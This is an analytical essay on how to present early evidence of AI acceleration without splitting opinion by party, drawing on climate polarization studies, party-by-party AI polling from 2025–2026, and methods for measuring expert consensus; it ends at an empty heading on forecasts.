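# Communicating early evidence of AI acceleration without dividing people by party: what the climate and vaccine record supports

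## How a risk becomes a party question

In political science, polarization means that supporters of rival parties move apart in their beliefs, including beliefs about matters of fact. American opinion on climate change is a much-studied example, and opinion on AI acceleration could become polarized too. AI acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress, especially one that occurs because AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. If it is happening, governments and employers have less time to prepare than they may think, and the public has reason to hear about it early, though early evidence is usually ambiguous.

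Suppose an AI company reports that its models now do a much larger share of its own research than they did six months ago. The figure may be right, but it may also depend on what the company chose to count, and a company can automate much of its work without speeding up its research. Scientists, officials and journalists who communicate such evidence want Republicans and Democrats alike to judge it on its merits and feel free to find it weak. If belief in the evidence starts to follow party, even much better evidence may change few minds. People who communicate about climate and vaccines have worked on this problem for years, and researchers have tested many of their methods in controlled trials.

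### Taking cues

Very few people can audit an AI company's figures or a climate model. Everyone else relies on people and groups they trust, which is a sensible way to handle most technical claims, including those about medicines and bridges. Once politicians take up a question, the trusted people are often party leaders. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about what people on their side think, with or without an argument. A voter who hears that the president she voted for is worried about something already has some reason to worry.

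*Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) reviews experiments that separate the effect of a party label from the effect of the argument itself. In one, Americans read arguments for and against drilling for oil, and the experimenters varied which party each argument came from. Republicans rated an argument as weak when it had a Democratic label and rated the same argument higher when it had a Republican one. Democrats also favoured their own side's arguments. In another experiment, participants read about a 2007 energy law with an endorsement from Democrats, an endorsement from Republicans or no endorsement. They supported the law when their own party endorsed it. When the other party endorsed it, they spent longer on the material and ended up opposing the law.

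Political cues do not shape opinion on every scientific dispute. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their rejection of evolution, although scientists agree on both subjects. A plausible explanation is that many people form their views on evolution at home or in church, long before they hear politicians discuss it, whereas few had an earlier view of global warming. AI acceleration is new, technical and remote from most people's daily lives, so it probably resembles climate change more than evolution in this respect.

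### Gaps, points and effect sizes

The partisan gap is the difference between the parties' average answers to the same question. Depolarization is a narrowing of that gap, whether or not average belief rises. Suppose 40% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats accept a claim, a gap of 30 percentage points. If a message raises those figures to 44% and 76%, belief rises in both parties but the gap grows to 32 points. If it raises them to 46% and 72%, belief also rises in both parties, but the gap shrinks to 26 points. The gap would also shrink if Democrats fell to 60% while Republicans stayed at 40%, but a communicator with good evidence would not want that result. Evaluating a message therefore requires measuring both average belief and the gap.

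A move from 40% to 44% is a change of 4 percentage points, although it means a tenth more Republicans than before. Many trials measure belief on a scale instead of asking yes-or-no questions, and the scales differ from trial to trial. To compare results, researchers take the average answer of people who saw the message, subtract the average of people who did not, and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. They call the result a standardized effect and write it as d, or as g when they correct for small samples. If the first group averages 62.5 on a 100-point scale, the second averages 60, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 2.5 divided by 25, or 0.1, which is a small effect. On a yes-or-no question where opinion is nearly evenly split, the standard deviation is about 50 points, so a d of 0.1 corresponds to about 5 percentage points.

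An effect of that size can be worthwhile when a message reaches millions of people. But researchers can't tell whether the message changes the partisan gap unless they calculate the effect for each party separately. A message with a d of 0.1 among both Republicans and Democrats leaves the gap about the same.

### American climate opinion before and after Kyoto

In December 1997 governments met in Kyoto, Japan, to agree on a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The Clinton administration had campaigned for the treaty at home, beginning with a White House conference on 6 October. President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore presented global warming as a real threat, while many prominent Republicans and conservatives voiced scepticism. Voters had not yet divided in the same way. Egan and Mullin, in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, write that Republicans and Democrats showed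 similar interest and concern when the issue first drew political attention.

Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, recorded global warming becoming a party question close to when it happened. Their interviewers telephoned 688 American adults in the weeks before the Kyoto conference and asked a new sample of 725 the same questions after it. News coverage increased sharply in between. The team counted 214 newspaper stories and 12 television stories on the subject from July to September, then 519 and 224 from October to December.

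National opinion barely stirred. Before the debate 77% of respondents said the world's temperature had probably been rising, and afterwards 79% did; the share expecting a future rise went from 74% to 75%. An analyst with only those figures would conclude that the campaign had done nothing. Krosnick and colleagues then separated the people who called themselves strong Democrats and strong Republicans:

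| Share agreeing, before → after | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73% → 87% | 68% → 69% | 5 → 18 |
| Warming will happen | 75% → 77% | 66% → 55% | 9 → 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88% → 94% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 14 |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

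All four gaps widened, but in different ways. On past warming, the Democratic figure rose while the Republican figure stayed the same. On future warming, the Republican figure fell by 11 points and the Democratic figure hardly changed. Support for foreign aid rose in both parties and the gap doubled, as in the invented example above.

These figures are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Each party group had between 73 and 115 people. A simple calculation from those sizes, ignoring the survey's weighting, gives a margin of error of about 18 points either way on each of the two 13-point increases, so chance alone could have produced much of the movement. The same respondents answered all four questions, so the agreement among the four rows adds less evidence than it seems to. The two surveys also reached different people, and strong Democrats made up about 17% of the first sample and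 10% of the second. If less committed people had stopped calling themselves strong Democrats, those who remained would look more united without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

Later polls make the 1997 result credible. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) analysed Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party identification mattered more and more to environmental concern, with especially clear polarization on global warming. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans, including independents who lean to either party, attribute climate change to human activity. The gap is 54 points and has been at least 46 in every Pew survey since 2016. Average concern has also risen. When Gallup first asked in 1997, 25% expected global warming to threaten people's way of life, and the share has stayed above 40% since 2016. The latest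 figures are 68% among Democrats and 12% among Republicans. A campaign that judged itself by the national average could count the last three decades as progress despite this party divide.

### Whose cues did the dividing?

A lack of accurate information does not explain the split very well. Krosnick and colleagues coded coverage from October to December 1997 and found that 61% of newspaper stories and 79% of television stories included a statement that warming was real, while 15% and 8% included doubt about its existence. Two years earlier, newspapers had reported the United Nations climate panel's announcement that scientists now agreed on a human cause.

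Another explanation is that people move toward the views of their own party's leaders and away from those of the other party's. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) compared a measure of climate scepticism, drawn from nearly 200 opinion polls taken between 1986 and 2014, with an automated count of party cues in news coverage. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. The researchers also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online, in which Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more doubt about it.

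Merkley and Stecula make the argument more forcefully in *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank. They report that since the 1990s, between 90% and 100% of Democratic leaders' messages in the news supported climate science or climate policy, while Republican messages were mixed. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. Gore is their main example. Around the time his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him, and the next year he appeared in more than half of Fox News's stories on climate change.

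The essay is advocacy as well as research, and the Breakthrough Institute links to a rebuttal. It disputes the better-known account that industry-funded think tanks and contrarian scientists manufactured the doubt, but accepts that such groups may well have influenced Republican office holders. Democratic politicians talk about climate change most when it is already a leading political fight, so the fight could be driving both their statements and Republican doubt. Republican cues may also have contributed, since by the essay's own count more than 40% of Republican rhetoric opposed climate science or climate policy during Barack Obama's second term. The experiment is better evidence that cues from the opposing party push people away, though reading one endorsement in an online survey is very different from twenty years of news. It remains unclear how much each of these influences contributed.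 Someone about to publish evidence of AI acceleration doesn't need that answer to see that an accurate statement can drive people away because of who makes it.

Merkley and Stecula describe a trade-off between how much attention an issue gets and how political it becomes, because attention brings in politicians, who take sides. The organizers of the Kyoto campaign may have found that trade-off acceptable. The share of Americans who called global warming extremely important to them personally rose from 9% to 11%, an increase that Krosnick and colleagues estimate at more than five million people. They suggest that raising this number may have been the administration's real aim. A president who needs pressure on Congress can accept a wider gap between the parties, but a scientist whose evidence is still ambiguous has less to gain from early supporters and more to lose from early opponents.

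### Defending an identity or trusting a source

Two explanations of polarized belief dominate the literature, and they recommend different remedies. The first is identity defence. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, argues that people accept or reject factual claims in ways that protect their standing in the groups they belong to. Once a belief about the climate signals party loyalty, he holds, correct information alone will not be enough. Communicators have to prevent or undo that link, so that a person can accept the evidence and remain a good Republican or a good Democrat. The second explanation is that most people are trying to get the answer right, but Republicans and Democrats trust different sources. On this view, accurate information should move both parties if each hears it from a source it trusts, and the gap should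 close as those sources come to agree.

The evidence doesn't settle whether people adopt their views from party leaders or use their own reasoning to defend their side. In Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, a magazine summary of the Kyoto surveys by the same team, the party gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject, but only from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. This suggests that people without a view adopted one from leaders they trust, though the groups are even smaller than those behind the main result. Kahan, by contrast, cites the finding that people who are best at avoiding misconceptions of science are also the most polarized on issues of this kind, as we would expect if they used their skill to defend a side. But skilled people may also follow the news more closely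 and hear more from party leaders. Guber found party sorting only where citizens had acquired information and become familiar with what party leaders were saying.

The same person can want both to stay in step with their group and to be accurate. Bayes and colleagues treat these as two goals whose strength varies with circumstances, and they ask researchers to test directly which is at work before attributing a result to either. They also note that backlash, in which a message makes its audience more opposed than before, is uncommon. People more often dismiss the message.

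Communicators have three kinds of tools for narrowing the gap, which rely on these explanations to different degrees. Consensus messages state how many of the relevant experts agree on a claim, so they depend on both parties trusting experts. Communicators can also have the evidence presented by a trusted messenger, someone the audience already believes. Some of these messengers are counter-stereotypical, meaning they take a position the audience doesn't expect from their side. Value and identity frames try to make it personally easier to agree. One such approach is moral reframing, which argues for a position from values the audience already holds. Another is self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something they value about themselves before they see unwelcome evidence.

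## Measuring how far opinion has already divided

Anyone about to publish evidence of AI acceleration needs to know whether Republicans and Democrats already judge such evidence differently. If they don't yet, the task is to prevent a partisan gap, for instance by keeping party leaders away from the announcement. If they do, the gap has to be closed, and it matters much more to find speakers whom the doubtful party trusts.

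A single poll question can't show which task it is. Pollsters ask whether the risk is real, whether AI is moving too fast, what government should do, and whom people trust to handle it. A Republican and a Democrat may both fear that people will lose control of AI and still disagree about whether the federal government should license it. That is ordinary politics, but disagreement about whether the risk exists is a much bigger problem for a scientist with new evidence.

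### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

Several polls break down opinion on AI by party. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst, polled a nationally representative sample in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026) and 1,320 adults, most of them the same people, in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

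Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results by 2024 vote, a stand-in for party. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked about the pace of AI on 24–28 September. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) gives the exact figures by party. The Associated Press's own story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, rounds them to about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans saying AI is developing too fast.

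| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk:** AI will threaten the future of humanity | UMass, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| **Risk:** at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Public First, September 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| **Risk:** AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| **Pace:** AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
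| **Policy:** government should regulate AI strictly | UMass, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| **Policy:** government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| **Policy:** pause AI development | Public First, September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| **Trust:** Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

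The parties are 5 to 11 points apart on whether the risk is real, compared with 54 points on the human causes of climate change. The 11-point figure adds up three answers from the Public First poll. Among both Trump voters and Harris voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so counting only this group shows no gap. Adding those who saw a significant risk produces a gap of 9 points, and adding those who saw a moderate risk makes it 11. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, stressed how closely the two sides agreed, but an editor could have used the same numbers for a story about division.

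The gap on pace is twice as large, but "too fast" combines a belief about speed with a judgement about whether that speed is bad. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that progress becomes fast on its own once it gets going, and added, "So the speed doesn't really bother me." She could accept all the evidence for AI acceleration and still not say that AI is moving too fast. The 22-point gap therefore doesn't show that Republicans doubt the evidence. To find out whether they do, pollsters would have to ask whether AI is improving faster than it was two years ago, and how much of the work of building new AI systems people think AI now does. The table has no question similar to either.

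The party gaps on policy run from 12 to 22 points, although majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation and thought that government had done too little. Eichen and colleagues conclude that Democrats and Republicans are "of one mind" on regulation. They report that party made no significant difference once they controlled for ideology, education, income and other characteristics. But holding ideology constant means comparing conservative Republicans with conservative Democrats, of whom there are few, and it removes much of what separates the parties in real life. The unadjusted gap, which was 12 points in that poll, is more relevant to a communicator, who has to address the parties as they are.

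### Trust in the parties on AI

Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. Pointer reports that 23% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Only about half of people who identify with a party said their own was better equipped. The Greek Courier (2026) reports similar results from an early March NBC News poll, in which 20% of voters named the Republicans, 19% the Democrats and 33% neither, while 24% said the parties were about the same. Both parties scored lower on AI than on any other issue NBC tested.

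Pollsters who make it harder to say "neither" get more partisan answers. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would do better on AI, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. In September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage, according to Rothschild (2026) in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, but two weeks later Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. Opinion may have shifted during two weeks of heavy AI news, but neither party can rely on a lead that depends this much on the pollster.

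Annenberg's researchers read the 65-point gap in the table as a sign of relatively low polarization, though it looks large beside these results. The same question produced gaps of 75 or 76 points when it was about immigration, inflation and the economy. AI also had the largest share of people, 24%, who said that Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would have done about the same. In the same survey, the parties were only 24 points apart on whether government had done too little. The two questions measure different things, and the contrast suggests that people readily fall back on party when a question names party leaders.

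### Why these gaps don't form a trend

In the Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points (YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, on a similar question, the figures were 71% and 66%, a gap of 5 (YouGov, 2026). In September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points. The gap between the parties appears to narrow in May and widen over the summer. Trump's rejection of calls for a slowdown could well have pushed Republicans and Democrats apart, but these polls can't show that it did.

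The polls offered people different answers. In YouGov's first poll, "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" add up to 100%. In the second they don't, and about a fifth of independents chose none of the three, which probably explains why the share of independents saying "too fast" fell from 69% to 59% in three weeks. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% of people chose the "not sure" option in February and 63% said "too quickly". In April, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), only 44% told Public First that AI was developing too quickly. National opinion is very unlikely to have gone from 63% to 44% to 71% between February and May.

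Pollsters also define the parties differently. Public First's vote-based groups leave out everyone who didn't vote for Harris or Trump, and those people seem to be the least decided. When asked about a pause, 22% of the whole sample didn't know, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. Annenberg gives two figures for the share of independents in a single survey who wanted more regulation. The figure is 72% in one document and 61% in another, which counts people who gave no party as independents.

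A trend needs the same question, put by the same pollster to the same kind of sample. Annenberg's two rounds meet that standard:

| Share agreeing, February–March → June–July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | 24 → 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | 18 → 15 |

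Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, rose sharply in both parties, while the gap between them hardly changed. A rough calculation from the size of the party groups gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way on the change in the gap. The true margin is smaller because most respondents answered both times, but it is still too wide to distinguish a small narrowing from no change. A large widening in the spring of 2026 is unlikely given these data.

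Two longer series suggest that Democrats are slowly becoming more worried about AI relative to Republicans. Prorev News' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduces a Pew analysis in which Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the shares were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, and the rise among Democrats was 10 points. The drift at first narrowed the gap between the parties, because Republicans had started out more concerned, but if it continues it will open a gap in the other direction.

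Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July, so it can't show any effect of that autumn's political fight over AI. Polls taken after the November midterms provide little evidence about any such effect. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports a Sacred Heart University poll of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey, in which more than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned about misleading AI-made political content. But that poll covers three states and a different risk. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed data centres in their community. Desjardins, Midura and Adams, in *Despite political divide, Americans often 'speak in one voice'*, quote Tatishe Nteta, who directs the UMass poll, as saying in late November that Americans "really do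 speak in one voice" on AI. He was describing majorities, which can hide a wide gap between the parties. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) covers a pre-election Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed a local AI data centre, a 30-point gap even though most people in each party agreed.

### How a sponsor's wording shifts the answers

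That 30-point gap is twice the 15 points Annenberg found on data centres in the summer. The pollsters' samples differed, and Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, as 21% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans did. Both polls come from independent university pollsters with no obvious stake in the result. A sponsor with a cause makes the same choices about wording but has a reason to prefer some answers.

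The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that describes itself as a policy and research firm that educates policymakers and the public (*Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 2026). For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. To its credit, it published the full wording of its questions and tried several versions of them. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59%, when it asked about national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%, when respondents chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation.

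The 78% came from a lopsided choice. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people will pick. A question on data centres isolates the effect of the alternative more cleanly. In that question, 57% preferred a local ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred the identically worded ban when the alternative came with safety requirements and job protections.

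Wording can also change or even reverse the partisan gap. The institute heads one section "Partisan differences are negligible" and cites gaps of 2 to 6 points on its main safety items. Elsewhere in the survey, Republicans were 11 points more supportive than Democrats of export controls on AI and 9 points more supportive of national-security testing. Democrats were 6 points more supportive of having government instead of companies lead on safety standards. A sponsor could therefore accurately headline a Republican lead, a Democratic lead or near agreement.

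The party gap also differed across the same sponsor's questions about reviewing AI models before release. In the June report, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported a formal review process. In an institute poll covered by the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review of the most advanced models before wide release.

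Chance also affects the measured gap between the parties. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Given groups of that size and the margin of error the institute reports for the whole sample, any one party gap is uncertain by about 8 to 10 points either way. A measured gap of 2 points could be a real gap of 10.

The institute's finding that both parties want some oversight is probably sound, because Annenberg and UMass found Republican majorities for regulation using quite different questions. Its claim of negligible differences is less well supported, because Annenberg found a 22-point gap when it asked whether government had done too little. That wording encourages people to judge the administration, which was Republican, as well as the policy.

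### A rule for reading the results

With the sample sizes above, a gap of less than about 10 points on a single question may be due to chance, and a single poll should not settle how far opinion has divided.

An issue is undivided if the partisan gap stays below 10 points both on whether the risk is real and on what to do about it, including when the same pollster repeats the question. Large numbers of people trust neither party. The communicator's job is then to keep the issue undivided.

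When the gap between the parties is below 10 points on the facts but clearly larger on remedies, opinion is dividing only on policy. People may still judge new evidence on its merits, as long as it isn't presented with one party's remedy. A wide gap on whether AI is moving "too fast" counts as a policy gap unless the parties also divide on a question about the speed itself.

The parties are dividing over the facts of an issue when the gap between them on whether something is happening exceeds 10 points and grows as a pollster repeats identical questions. The clearest sign is that belief falls in one party while it holds steady or rises in the other, as when strong Republicans' belief in future warming fell in 1997.

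By this rule, opinion on AI in late 2026 is dividing by party on policy. The gaps on risk, at 5 to 11 points, are near the threshold, and we can't yet tell from the polls whether they are growing. They also rest on loosely held opinions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Annenberg asked the same people to forecast AI's impact twice, four months apart, and found only a moderate correlation (0.64) between their answers. Party leaders have plenty of room to shape opinions this unsettled, so for now the goal is to prevent a party gap on the facts.

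## Establishing what experts agree on

While public opinion about AI is unsettled, a clear statement of what experts think could reach people before their party leaders do. Such a statement is only honest if someone has asked the experts. Climate researchers did this several times, and their finding of 97% agreement became the model for consensus messages. Researchers have also published many expert opinions on AI acceleration, but most of them can't be used to work out what percentage of experts agree.

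### Where the 97% came from

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) made the best-known count in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. The project began among volunteers at Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics' arguments. They searched a database of academic journals for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944 of them. Two volunteers independently rated whether each abstract accepted that humans are causing global warming, without seeing who wrote the paper or which journal published it. The pairs disagreed on a third of the ratings at first and on 16% after comparing notes. Another person settled the remaining disagreements.

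| Position in the abstract | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Calls the cause uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | left out |

The 97% figure means that 3,896 of the 4,014 abstracts that expressed a view accepted human-caused warming. It leaves out the two-thirds of papers whose abstracts expressed no view. To check their readings, Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text. The 1,200 who replied rated 2,142 papers. The share with no position fell to 36%, and 97.2% of the remaining papers accepted human-caused warming.

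Critics most often object that Cook and colleagues left out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. Cook and colleagues reply that scientists rarely restate what their field has settled, and their own check supports them. When asked to rate their own papers, authors rated more than half of those whose abstracts took no position as accepting human-caused warming. Only 14% of the authors they emailed replied, and the others may have felt differently, but doubt doesn't seem to explain most of the neutral abstracts. Leaving these papers out is therefore defensible, as long as nobody reports the result as "97% of papers" or "97% of scientists".

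The objection about what the papers agreed to is stronger. Cook and colleagues introduce the consensus as the view that human activity is very likely causing *most* of the current warming. But their count of endorsements includes abstracts that only describe humans as contributing, and others that take human-caused warming for granted, for instance by treating carbon storage in soil as a way to limit climate change. Critics note in a piece carried by Ikon London Magazine that the team's data file lists 64 abstracts, 0.5% of the sample, as explicitly stating the stronger claim. They are right that the 97% doesn't measure agreement with "most". But their 0.5% understates agreement, because it counts every abstract that gives no figure for the human share as a failure to agree, even though only 78 abstracts rejected human-caused warming in any form.

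Other criticisms matter less. The volunteers accepted the consensus and could have read it into ambiguous abstracts, but the papers' own authors gave ratings that leaned further towards acceptance. The exact figure also depends slightly on the counting rule. Cook and colleagues gave 98.2% on an earlier poster, and dropping the 40 "uncertain" abstracts from the published count would give 98.0%. They also cite two surveys of publishing climate scientists, from 2009 and 2010, that found 97–98% agreement by other methods. An accurate short version would be that about 97% of climate papers that take a position accept that humans are causing global warming. This is less catchy than the slogan, but it gives opponents much less to attack.

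### Counting experts on a new question

To repeat the exercise for AI, a communicator should begin with a sentence that believers and sceptics will interpret the same way. "AI is accelerating" is too ambiguous, because it could mean that AI systems are improving, that they are improving at an increasing rate, or that they are improving because AI is doing AI research. A usable version might be "AI tools made AI research at least 25% faster over the past year than it would have been without them", which experts can accept, reject or say they can't judge.

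The organizers have to decide who counts as an expert before they see any answers. Researchers at AI companies have access to internal data but also have money and reputations at stake, while academics are more independent but see less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from both groups, conducted in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear technical path to automated AI research, while the academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. When groups differ this much, the overall percentage depends on the mix. If 80% of company researchers and 40% of academics accept a claim, a panel with three company researchers for every academic will show 70% agreement, and a panel with the opposite mix will show 50%. The organizers should therefore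 report each group separately.

Surveys of AI researchers should draw names at random from a list fixed in advance, such as everyone who published at the main machine-learning conferences in the past two years. Field and colleagues recruited differently, inviting 182 people, of whom 25 agreed to an interview. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and ten came through recommendations or professional contacts. This is a sensible way to collect a range of arguments, but it doesn't measure how common each view is. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, which doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers think so.

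People sometimes appear to disagree because they understand a question differently. The Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again, can separate misunderstanding from real dispute. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took 272 experts through three such rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the panel estimated a 21.5% chance (interval 16.9% to 26.4%) that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organizations carried on as they were. Saeri and colleagues present these figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but some panellists may still drift towards the average, so the first-round answers are worth publishing too.

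The total should include everyone who answers. Suppose 200 experts reply, and 120 agree with the claim, 30 disagree and 50 can't judge. The rule behind the 97% would leave out the 50 and report 80% agreement, but counting everyone gives 60%. Silence may well mean assent on a settled question, but on a new one "I can't judge" is usually a real answer, and a communicator who hides it will look dishonest once somebody checks. A fair report would give all three figures (60% agreed, 15% disagreed and 25% could not judge), along with the number of people invited and the dissenters' main reason.

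Most existing sources on AI acceleration don't meet these standards, but they can still indicate roughly where experts agree if we separate the questions of what the measurements show, what is causing the change, what will happen next and what governments should do.

### Agreement on the measurements

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, the length of task they can complete with about 50% success. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both measures have risen a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks lasting seconds in 2023. The paper's 22 authors include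 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

A rising score alone doesn't show acceleration. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and they would regard an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less, as a change in kind. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) rely on Epoch's index but warn that both that index and METR's time horizon have flaws. They also list estimates of how quickly AI developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing power. Two recent estimates of this basic quantity, both for the whole development process, differ widely, at 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year.

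Experts seem to agree that the published data are inadequate. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they want companies to release, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report them. A communicator can safely say that AI systems' abilities have grown quickly and that outsiders can't yet measure how much AI contributes to its own development. Nobody has counted the experts who accept either statement, so neither should come with a percentage.

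### Partial agreement on the causes

Communicators easily confuse three claims: that AI does much of the work of AI research, that this speeds up the research, and that the speed-up is strong enough to sustain itself. The evidence gets weaker from the first claim to the third.

AI's share of research and development work has clearly grown, at least by the companies' own figures. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. It is harder to establish whether the research itself has sped up. Cunningham and colleagues collect surveys in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers reported about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an influential 2025 study that found AI made engineers less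 productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster coding need not mean faster research if experiments still take as long to run. Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration, though this doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The claim that the speed-up sustains itself has had the most careful treatment. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI adds to research effort, research effort makes AI development more efficient, and greater efficiency produces better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

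- the return to research, meaning how much faster efficiency grows when research effort grows faster, which they set at about 1;
- the gain in research effort from each extra point on Epoch's index, which nobody has measured well;
- the gain in capability from greater efficiency, which they put at about 6.5.

The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed the reported fourfold productivity gain was accurate. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point, well short of the threshold.

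They think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and correcting it would lower the estimate further. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and they think the return has been increasing. Errors in the other two numbers would move the threshold. The calculation is evidence that the loop was probably not self-sustaining by mid-2026, with a lot of room for error.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the claim, and each team thanks the other's lead author for comments. The papers contain one calculation that both groups accept, so a tally of expert opinion that treated them as separate findings would count it twice.

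### No agreement on the forecasts

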